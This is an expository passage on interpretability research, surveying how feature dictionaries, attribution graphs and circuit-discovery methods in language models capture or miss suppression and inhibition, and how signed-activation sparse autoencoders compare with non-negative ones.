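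The encoder's biases caused a problem in addition to the sign restriction. They were so large compared with the steering vector that a vector of zeros produced almost the same list of most active latents. Mayne and colleagues propose applying the dictionary to the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the results. This allows negative values and gives the dictionary only the kind of input it was trained on, but they had not yet tested it.

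The same problem could arise if someone used a dictionary trained on the residual stream to interpret the output of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. This output points against the direction for "love", and the dictionary might well lack a latent for the opposite of that direction. A dictionary trained on attention head outputs would be a better choice.

### An active latent can suppress a word

As with a neuron, a latent's direct effect on a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction and the token's unembedding direction. The dot product can be negative even though the activation can't, so a latent with an activation of 4 and a dot product of −0.5 lowers the token's logit by 2.

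Kissane and colleagues found latents of this kind in the attention output of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. One, latent 1610, lowers the score of a token that appeared earlier in the text, and it activates because the layer attends to that earlier occurrence. Both behaviors are signs of copy suppression. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* lists suppression features as a family alongside features that copy names or detect repeated words.

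Kissane and colleagues also traced the suppression latents to a particular head. They trained the dictionary on the outputs of all twelve heads, placed end to end before the model combines them. Each latent's direction therefore has twelve segments, one per head, and a segment's length indicates how much that head contributes. Head 10.7 contributed most to the suppression latents. Using a non-negative dictionary, they had found the same head that McDougall and colleagues had identified from its weights and behaviour.

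Dictionaries trained on the residual stream also contain suppressing latents. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents that raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* applies the statistics that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons to latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Some of these latents have negative skew, which suggests they lower the scores of a set of tokens, but the boundary between them and latents that divide the vocabulary in two is unclear.

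A dictionary that can represent suppression may still fail to learn it. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of late attention layers with the dictionaries' reconstructions, GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name on the name task became stronger. The researchers suspect that the reconstructions left out the negative name movers, which would have this effect, but they did not test this, and the model's predictions also changed in other ways. They suggest that late layers need a separate latent for each name, and that each of these is active too rarely for the dictionary to learn it easily. Signed dictionaries would have the same problem with rare latents.

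### How far below zero?

A non-negative activation loses the difference between −0.1 and −8, because both become zero. This difference could matter for predicting what happens when something in the model changes. A slightly weaker inhibiting signal would be enough to switch on a latent that promotes refusal if it is at −0.1, but would leave it off if it is at −8.

The lost number is easy to recover, since the encoder computes it just before applying the activation function. It is harder to interpret, because a latent's pre-activation can be very negative without anything inhibiting it. In the earlier comparison of three targets, the inhibited latent had a pre-activation of −1 when the source was present, while the one that would have been off without any inhibition had −4.

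A large negative dot product with a latent's encoder direction can be normal, because the encoder's bias can offset it. In the Gemma dictionary that Mayne and colleagues used, ordinary activations point strongly against the encoder direction of latent 4888, and a bias of 86.20 brings its pre-activation back to around zero. Training also doesn't directly correct the size of a negative pre-activation, so differences in size may not be meaningful. ReLU turns both −0.1 and −8 into zero, which gives the same reconstruction and the same loss.

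Bolik and colleagues used pre-activations to investigate why latents disappear. They gave Gemma 3 270M sentences such as "This is a shovel", then versions with up to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, 20 to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone switched off when adjectives were added, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

The researchers applied the same dictionary to the residual stream at earlier layers and found that, after one adjective, about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers had been active earlier. They then sorted the pre-activations of these latents into those near zero and those clearly below it. For JumpReLU dictionaries, "near zero" meant no further from zero than the learned threshold. At the noun, around 80% were near zero and only a few were clearly negative.

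In this experiment, setting negative values to zero concealed little, because few of them were far below zero. Bolik and colleagues conclude that most of these latents were removed rather than suppressed by a negative component. But a value would also end up near zero if a later component subtracted exactly what an earlier one wrote, so the pre-activations can't rule out this kind of erasure. Adding an adjective to a noun also may not cause much inhibition, and a test on questions that a model refuses could turn out differently.

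In a TopK dictionary, only k latents can be active at once, so a new latent can displace an old one whose pre-activation hasn't changed. Bolik and colleagues note that these dictionaries can't keep all the old latents while adding new ones. A latent may therefore disappear because of the dictionary's limit on active latents, even if nothing in the model inhibited it.

### Signals that cancel before the dictionary reads them

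The residual stream is a sum, and a dictionary that reads it receives only the total. Suppose two components write along the same direction, the dictionary has a latent for exactly that direction, and the encoder adds no bias.

| Earlier component writes | Later component writes | Total | Non-negative activation | Signed activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| +5 | −3 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
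| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | −5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Allowing negative activations changes only the last row, where a second non-negative latent pointing the opposite way would also show the 3. In the second and fourth rows, the suppression has already happened and left no separate trace. The six heads that Dao and colleagues studied are close to the case in the fourth row, since they remove nearly everything that an earlier head wrote.

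Researchers have to read the model in more than one place to see the cancellation. They can compare the residual stream before and after the later component, or train a dictionary on that component's output. In the second row, such a dictionary could have an active latent that writes −3, even if the dictionary allows only non-negative activations.

What a dictionary loses also depends on which activations it is trained on. If two heads in the same layer write +5 and −3, a dictionary trained on the layer's total output gets only +2 as input. Kissane and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the heads' outputs before the model adds them together, which keeps the two values separate. But each head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so +5 from one word and −3 from another still partly cancel within the head.

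### Labels that leave out suppression

Even when a dictionary contains a suppressing latent, its label may not mention suppression. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model what those texts have in common. The resulting label describes when the latent is active rather than what it does. For example, neurons that lower the probability of years tend to fire just before a year, so their labels would probably describe them as predicting years.

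Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how well such labels describe a latent's effect. They amplified one latent while the model wrote some text, did the same with two random latents, and asked a judge model which text matched the first latent's label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For latents from Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time when labels were based on the texts that most activate the latent, and 56.5% of the time when they were based on the tokens that the latent most promotes and suppresses.

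This test works better for promotion than for suppression. A judge can easily see when amplifying a latent makes the model write about war. But if amplifying a latent makes the model less likely to use feminine words, the judge has to notice their absence, and a short text might not have contained any anyway.

The choice of example texts also affects the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares labels based only on the most activating texts with labels based on a sample from all activating texts. A model then used the labels to predict which texts would activate a latent. For one latent, its predictions were 93% accurate with the label from the broader sample and 74% accurate with the label from the top texts. For a latent related to food, they were 89% accurate with the label from the top texts and 54% accurate with the label from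 randomly chosen ones. Neither labeling method uses the latent's effect on the output.

Looking only at the most promoted tokens is another way to miss suppression. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* describes latent 2896 in GPT-2 small, which raises the scores of masculine terms such as "Mr". The ten tokens it lowers most are mainly feminine, and it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". It may well suppress words relating to women, but the test that finds suppression features by their negative skew would have missed it, because its scores lack that skew.

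Listing the suppressed tokens is easy, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) includes them in the labelling model's input. In one example, a latent responds to "on", promotes "behalf" and suppresses "on" and "in". The promoted token suggests that the latent completes the phrase "on behalf", and the suppressed tokens suggest that it also helps to rule out a second preposition. However, these lists are often noisy, and for many latents the most suppressed tokens have no recognisable theme.

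Neither list helps with some latents. Sun and colleagues found a pair in Gemma 2 2B whose combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing the direction of one of them lowered the entropy, but much less when they held the final normalisation's divisor fixed. The pair therefore seems to represent the same kind of damping that entropy neurons produce. Such latents tend to promote tokens that the model rarely saw in training, and a label based on those tokens would not show that the latents affect the model's confidence in every word.

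## Why do circuit diagrams leave out suppression, and what brings it back?

A feature dictionary may contain latents that suppress words, but explaining one answer still requires finding which of millions of latents mattered. An attribution graph narrows the choice by showing only latents active on the prompt. This works for a latent that is suppressing something, but not when the answer depends on a latent being off. Many searches for important attention heads have a related problem because they keep only the heads that help with the task.

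### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder alone is too inaccurate. In an 18-layer research model, the modified version's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. For each graph, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the only remaining nonlinear step is each latent's activation function.

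The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder's errors and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s→t) measures how strongly the source's output feeds into the target's input. The edges into a latent add up to its pre-activation. Because w(s→t) can be negative, one latent can have a negative edge to another.

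Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If the matrix A holds the results, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning first keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. Because the calculation uses absolute values, pruning is as likely to keep a strong negative edge as an equally strong positive one. The paper also mentions setting negative edges to zero when calculating influence, which would give inhibition no weight.

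### Suppression by active latents

Graphs built this way do contain suppression. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", latents related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found more examples in GPT-2 small, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. The model has neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, and the researchers tested whether a cross-layer transcoder would recover this mechanism. They ranked latents by the absolute size of their effects on the ten most likely tokens. One of the top latents strongly lowered the scores of years below about 15 and raised those of later years.

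Another latent, ranked 14th of 137, raised low numbers and lowered high ones, roughly the opposite of what the task requires. A ranking that counted only helpful effects could have missed it. But the latents were less tidy than the neurons. One latent's effect depended little on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790.

The pruning step may still undervalue successful suppression. It weights each candidate token by its final probability, so the more a latent suppresses a token, the less its direct effect on that token counts. In the earlier example, a component cut the probability of "love" from 71% to 24%. If a latent did this, its edge to "love" would be weighted by 0.24, or by only 0.01 if it cut the probability to 1%.

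### Latents that are off

A latent with an activation of zero has no effect on anything later, so the graph leaves it out. So if a source switches off a latent that is on by default, the graph shows neither the latent nor the source's effect on it.

Longer chains disappear too. If the silenced latent would have inhibited a third one, the source indirectly helps the third latent become active. The graph leaves out this effect because the path runs through the silenced latent, whose outgoing edges are all zero.

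Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active latents matter, and give the "can't answer" circuit as a counterexample. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. They can add an inactive latent to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but one of the main attractions of these graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for.

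The main checks on the graphs don't cover this gap. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graph and measured how much the later ones changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. But the comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graph's signs were right. It also divided each change by the latent's original activation, so it could not measure changes in latents that started at zero.

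*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images as well as text, and its graphs still include only active latents.

### Finding latents that could have been active

Comparing two prompts is the only remedy Ameisen and colleagues report using successfully. They looked for latents that were active on at least one prompt of a pair, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin. This reduces tens of millions of inactive latents to a manageable number, but the researcher has to choose a suitable second prompt. A latent that is off on both prompts stays hidden, and many differences between the prompts have nothing to do with inhibition. Latents specific to Jordan, for example, are off for Batkin because the question doesn't mention Jordan.

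Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for latents that are "one ablation away" from being active. A researcher would remove each active latent in turn and record which inactive ones switch on. This method needs no second prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues report no results from it. With about 235 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt would require about 4,700 ablations.

The method would also miss inhibition that several latents share. Suppose a target has a default of 2 and two sources each subtract 3. Its pre-activation is −4, and removing either source raises it only to −1, so the target stays off. The default "no" in Gemma 3 27B would be a difficult case because so many latents help inhibit the features behind it. The method could also make the opposite error, since a latent just below its threshold might switch on after almost any small change.

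*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (October 2026) takes a more direct approach to inactive latents, using a score called counterfactual activation potential to look for suppressed features. Its results vary between models.

Once a researcher has chosen an inactive latent, tracing what keeps it off is much easier. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted attribution graphs to FLUX.1, an image-generation model. Its graphs break down the target's pre-activation instead of its activation, so they work as well for a value of −1 as for a value of 2. The sources still have to be active, though, and the method doesn't identify which inactive latents are worth explaining.

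Their graphs also leave out constant contributions, such as biases. If a latent has a default of 2 and an inhibitory input of −3, the graph would show the −3 but might not show the 2. A reader would then see that something inhibits the latent, but not that the latent would otherwise be on. Mazur and colleagues also simplify their graphs by adding up each latent's effects across all positions in the image or text. They note that this can hide cancellation, such as when a latent contributes +5 at one position and −5 at another.

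### Reading weights without a prompt

Researchers can also examine the weights between latents directly, since a negative weight exists whether or not the target is active. For two latents in a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues add up everything the source writes before the target's layer and take the dot product of that sum with the direction the target reads. The result, called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt.

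Superposition creates interference that makes weights hard to interpret, because even latents that never influence each other in practice can have large weights between them. For example, many of the largest weights for a latent that promotes the names of games connected it to apparently unrelated latents.

An obvious way to filter out interference is to favour pairs that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight V_ij from latent i to latent j by a measure of joint activity:

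adjusted weight = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

E[ ] is the average over a large body of text. This adjustment made many more of the connections interpretable, but it handles inhibition badly. If latent i switches latent j off every time, at least one of the two activations is always zero, so their product is always zero. The adjusted weight is then zero too, even if the original weight was −10. The adjustment therefore removes links through which one latent always switches another off, while a weaker link that only reduces j's activation from 4 to 1 would survive. Ameisen and colleagues point out this problem themselves.

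They also examined the weights of 1,000 latents, using about 150 million tokens of text to see which pairs were ever active together. One of the clearest differences was that large negative weights were less common among these pairs than among all pairs, which could be a sign of successful inhibition. But even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together. A large negative weight between two such latents could therefore be either complete inhibition or interference. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the target would be active without the source.

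The adjustment also changes other connections, making some tiny virtual weights large. *Circuit Insights* warns that the results depend on the text used to measure joint activity.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject avoids some of these problems. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Two latents did not have to be active on the same problems, so this filter, unlike the other one, can keep a link by which one latent always silences another. This approach requires a subject narrow enough to cover thoroughly, and virtual weights leave out effects that pass through attention.

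### Searches that keep only what helps

The bias against suppression predates attribution graphs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from an altered prompt, then measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

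On the name task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.0575 produced a circuit with nine heads. All nine belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, were missing. They appeared only in a search with a much lower threshold, about 0.004, which kept 443 of 32,923 connections and included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

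When ACDC's objective was to maximise the logit difference instead, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because it removes any head whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would keep a helpful head whose removal lowers the logit difference by 1. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes it at any positive threshold.

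Maximising the logit difference can also produce circuits that perform the task better than the model they are supposed to explain. Some circuits for the name task reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same kind of prompt. Conmy and colleagues consider such circuits inaccurate and generally recommend KL divergence, which penalises a change in the predictions whether or not it helps with the task.

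They tried two other ways to keep negative components. One was to match the full model's logit difference rather than maximise it. This was unstable, and in one run the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Whenever it rose above the full model's, the search discarded components it would otherwise have kept.

The other was to keep any connection whose removal changed the logit difference by more than the threshold in either direction. This should protect negative heads, but it matched the known circuit even less well than maximising the logit difference did. Ranking by absolute effect worked better in a different algorithm, which estimates each component's effect from gradients. With the logit difference as the metric, that algorithm scored 0.84 for agreement with the known circuit, where 1 is perfect, while ACDC scored 0.59. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87. These scores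 cover the whole circuit, so they don't show how well each method found the negative heads.

### Two ways to score a circuit

*MIB* treats finding the components that help and reproducing the whole model's behaviour as separate goals, and scores each one. Both scores use a measure called faithfulness. If m is the logit difference, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(model) − m(empty circuit))

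A value of 1 means the circuit and the model have the same logit difference. Suppose three heads contribute +4, +2 and −3, their effects are additive, and the empty circuit scores zero.

| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| +4 and +2 | 6 | 2.00 |
| +4 and −3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| All three | 3 | 1.00 |

Adding heads in order of how much they help produces the circuit in the second row after two steps, and adding them in order of absolute effect produces the one in the third. The second-row circuit performs better than the model because it leaves out a head that the model uses.

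The benchmark builds circuits of many sizes and plots faithfulness against the share of connections included. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, so higher values mean a method found more of the helpful components. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so lower values mean a closer match to the full model. The benchmark adds connections in order of signed effect when computing the ratio, and in order of absolute effect when computing the distance. The table gives results on the name task for one of the best methods, which estimates effects from gradients at several points between the original and altered prompts.

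| Model | Performance ratio, signed ranking | Distance from model, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 0.01 |

In all four models, circuits built from the most helpful connections far outperformed the full model on average. Measuring each connection's effect exactly gave GPT-2 small an even higher ratio of circuit to full-model performance, 2.30. Opposition is therefore common on this task, not only in the model where researchers first noticed negative heads. But a connection with a negative effect could be raising the wrong name rather than suppressing the right one. On arithmetic, the ratio for Llama was only 0.99, so leaving out the opposition matters much less on some tasks.

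The small distances in the last column show that ranking by absolute effect can reproduce a model's behaviour closely. The benchmark compares behaviour, whereas Conmy and colleagues, whose result looks less encouraging, judged circuits by agreement with a known circuit. The benchmark's score is also a poor guide to small circuits, which are the easiest to study, because circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range over which it averages.

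A circuit can also match the model without its negative components. If it omits one head that adds 2 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 2, its faithfulness is still 1. Ranking by absolute effect still misses inactive latents, because removing a latent whose activation is already zero has no effect.

### Signed contributions to attention

Attribution graphs also miss inhibition of attention, because they hold the attention weights fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended there rather than elsewhere. In the name task, such a graph could show a name mover head copying "Mary" but would leave out the S-inhibition heads' influence on where that head attends.

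Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. Let x_q and x_k be the residual streams at the query and key positions. If a_i and b_j are the activations of sparse autoencoder latents at these positions, and d_i and d_j are their directions, then the attention score is

x_qᵀ W_QK x_k ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

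plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of latents. It can be negative even though both activations are positive, because the sign comes from the head's weights.

For example, suppose a head gives "John" and "Mary" equal scores, and a pair of latents then contributes −2 to the score for "John". If there are no other words to attend to, the softmax gives "John" 12% of the attention and "Mary" 88%. As with logits, adding 2 to the score for "Mary" would have had the same effect. Listing the contributions separately shows which one happened.

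Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found two groups of heads, which they called concordance heads and discordance heads, that attended from the colour back to "banana". The combination of "banana" and "yellow" raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed both effects. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

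To test this, they kept the question about yellow but changed the queries of these heads, turning one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also appeared to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so their role is not specific to colours.

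The difference between the two groups is also visible in their weights, without a feature dictionary. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. Broadly, this means that concordance heads attend where the query and key match, and discordance heads attend where they don't.

The method has drawbacks. To keep track of which head carries each effect, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. Effects that pass through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied. Testing an explanation can also require changing many heads at once. In the Aunt Sally example, they had to change about 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention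 isn't frozen, as in self-repair.

Attention is a competition between positions, so explaining why a head attended to "Mary" may require knowing what lowered its score for "John". Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions at every position, but they still have to pick out the important ones by hand. Their method also counts only active latents, so it leaves out any latent that is off at either position.

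## What do feature dictionaries with signed activations find?

Since 2025, several groups have trained feature dictionaries in which a latent's activation can be negative. One latent can then cover both directions along a line, where a non-negative dictionary needs two. If requiring non-negative activations were hiding suppression, these dictionaries should reveal it. So far they have saved some space and improved some steering results, but they have revealed little about suppression, and the two sides of a latent seldom have opposite meanings.

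### Keeping the largest values of either sign

AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in October 2025, keeps the k pre-activations furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. The table shows the result for the five pre-activations used earlier, with k = 2.

| Pre-activation | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | 0 | −8 |

If the five directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the pre-activations are the exact amounts present, TopK's squared error is 0.5² + 0.1² + 8² = 64.26, while AbsTopK's is 2² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 4.26. But a TopK dictionary with a sixth latent, pointing the opposite way from the last one, would keep 8 and 6 and have the same error as AbsTopK. The advantage of AbsTopK therefore depends on how often a trained dictionary lacks the opposite latent and on the resources needed to store one.

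Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each dictionary had 16 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. The researchers set k to about a tenth of the number of dimensions, which gave 51 active latents in Pythia-70M and 256 in Qwen3-4B. In most models and for most sparsity levels, AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other two, and its reconstructions did less harm to the model's predictions. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

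The paper does give scores for six probing and steering tasks. In one, spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier learns to rely on gender, and the test measures how much of its accuracy returns after researchers set gender-related latents to zero. AbsTopK scored highest on this task in all eight layers tested, leading the next-best dictionary by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

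Across six tasks and eight layers, AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. In 22 of the 40 wins its lead was 0.02 or less, and the scores have no error bars. The overall pattern favours AbsTopK, but many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

### Steering with and without labels

Zhu and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with difference-in-means vectors, which earlier work had found better for steering. A difference-in-means vector is the model's average activation on examples with a concept minus its average on examples without it. The steering vector that Mayne and colleagues decomposed was one of these. The method needs labelled examples for every concept, while a dictionary learns its directions without labels.

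The comparison measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model and layer | Test | No steering | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
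| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK and difference in means never scored more than a point apart. Difference in means produced the safer model in three of the four layers, and AbsTopK preserved general ability at least as well in all four. AbsTopK's clearest gain over TopK was in Gemma, where steering lowered the MMLU score by about one point instead of three or more. TopK achieved nearly all of the safety improvement.

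None of these scores shows that one latent represents two opposed concepts. The paper's only example of such a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in pairs of sentences that differ only in that word. The example shows that such latents can exist, but not how common they are.

### A less favourable test

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, independently tested AbsTopK while studying whether training a dictionary twice gives the same result. AbsTopK made the results more consistent, but it did worse than TopK on most other measures. These are their results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time.

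| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.381 | 0.330 |
| Zeroing one concept's latents affects only that concept | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Similarity of dictionaries from different training runs | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Overlap between runs in which latents are active | 0.398 | 0.631 |

Reconstruction was also worse on DINOv2, an image model (0.235 against 0.217). AbsTopK did clearly better on artificial data, cutting the error from 0.447 to 0.318 in one test, but Nelson and colleagues had generated those data by adding up directions with positive and negative coefficients, which favors a signed code. The results on Pythia and DINOv2 suggest that real activations have less of this structure, although Nelson and colleagues think differences in training may explain why their results were the opposite of those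 Zhu and colleagues got.

Part of the problem may be the encoder, which selects all the active latents in one step. When Nelson and colleagues had it revise the selection over five steps, and penalized overlap between directions that are used together, the error on Pythia fell to 0.148. They didn't give TopK the same improvements, so this doesn't show that signed activations were responsible. The dictionaries also became slightly less consistent across training runs than TopK's.

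### A dead zone with two sides

AbsTopK always keeps k latents, even if some are barely relevant. In May 2026, Wieciech and colleagues introduced a sign-aware gated autoencoder that instead learns a threshold for each latent. It builds on the gated sparse autoencoder, an older non-negative design that computes whether a latent is active separately from how active it is.

Each latent has one direction d, which serves for both reading and writing. The encoder subtracts a bias b from the input and measures how far the result points along that direction:

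t = d · (x − b)

It then computes a gate value π = αt + β and compares it with a threshold θ. In the simplest version of the design, the activation is

- max(0, gt + m) if π is above θ,
- −max(0, −gt + m) if π is below −θ,
- 0 in between, which is the dead zone.

Suppose α and g are 1, β and m are 0, and θ is 1. A t of 0.8 falls in the dead zone and gives 0, while a t of 3 gives 3 and a t of −3 gives −3. The threshold only determines whether the latent is active, so it doesn't shrink the activation as the usual sparsity penalty does. Wieciech and colleagues also tried separate thresholds and gains for the two sides, but this made almost no difference, and they recommend the simpler version.

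Signed activations are attractive because they allow a smaller dictionary. If a share p of the features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs H(1 − p/2) latents where a non-negative one needs H, by the formula given earlier. The full version adds three numbers to each latent, whose direction already has 2,048 in the models tested, so it saves parameters once p exceeds about 0.3%.

A test on artificial data confirmed the formula under ideal conditions. The data contained 128 quantities, each of which could be positive or negative. A signed dictionary with 128 latents had the same reconstruction error (0.00996) as a non-negative one with 256 latents. A non-negative dictionary with 128 latents had an error of 0.01298 and mostly failed to capture the negative values.

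### Half the width at six sites

Nobody knows p in real models, so Wieciech and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They trained signed dictionaries with 16,384 latents and non-negative gated ones with 32,768 on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream halfway through Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They also trained non-negative dictionaries with 16,384 latents. The table gives the signed dictionary's result minus the non-negative one's, with an average of about 64 active latents per token. R² is the share of activation variance that the reconstruction explains, and dead latents are those that never activate.

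| Site | R², against double width | Share dead, against double width | R², against same width | Share dead, against same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia residual | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3 MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3 attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
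| SmolLM3 residual | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

The signed dictionaries matched or beat dictionaries twice as wide at three of the six sites and were slightly worse at the other three. At the attention sites, the gap widened when more latents were active, reaching 0.025 in SmolLM3. The share of dead latents was 0.35 to 0.82 lower than in the double-width dictionaries. The reduction was smaller relative to dictionaries of the same width, and at one site the signed dictionary had a higher share of dead latents.

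Dead latents also make the difference in width misleading. On Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the larger dictionary's latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use, while the signed dictionary used nearly all of its 16,384. The signed dictionary was half as wide but had almost twice as many latents in use, so its success doesn't show that half of the features came in opposite pairs.

Signed activations can't fully explain Wieciech and colleagues' advantage either. At the same site, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, AbsTopK had no dead latents but explained only 0.666 of the variance, compared with 0.711 for the non-negative gated dictionary and 0.741 for the signed gated one. So AbsTopK reconstructed worse than a non-negative dictionary in this study too, though the two designs also differ in their encoders. The advantage seems to come from combining signed activations with learned thresholds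 and an extra training signal for the gates, without which 98% of latents died.

At full width, training the signed dictionary on SmolLM3's residual stream failed. With about 64 latents active, R² averaged −0.006, no better than always predicting the average activation, while the other designs stayed at 0.99 or above. With about 28 active, R² in one run fell to about −4.3. In the main runs, the failure typically began within about ten steps of when the thresholds became trainable. Making them trainable later didn't help, and all 12 runs in a follow-up experiment collapsed.

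The half-width dictionary worked well at this site, but its training also occasionally reset the thresholds of dead latents. Without these resets, many half-width runs became unstable too. No run with resets collapsed at either width, although a few full-width runs got worse during training. The failure is therefore probably a training problem with a known fix, and is weak evidence about signed codes in general.

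### Do the two sides mean opposite things?

Wieciech and colleagues thought a latent could represent "pressure too high" on one side and "pressure too low" on the other. To test this, they ran a blinded audit of 150 latents, 25 from each site, all active on both sides.

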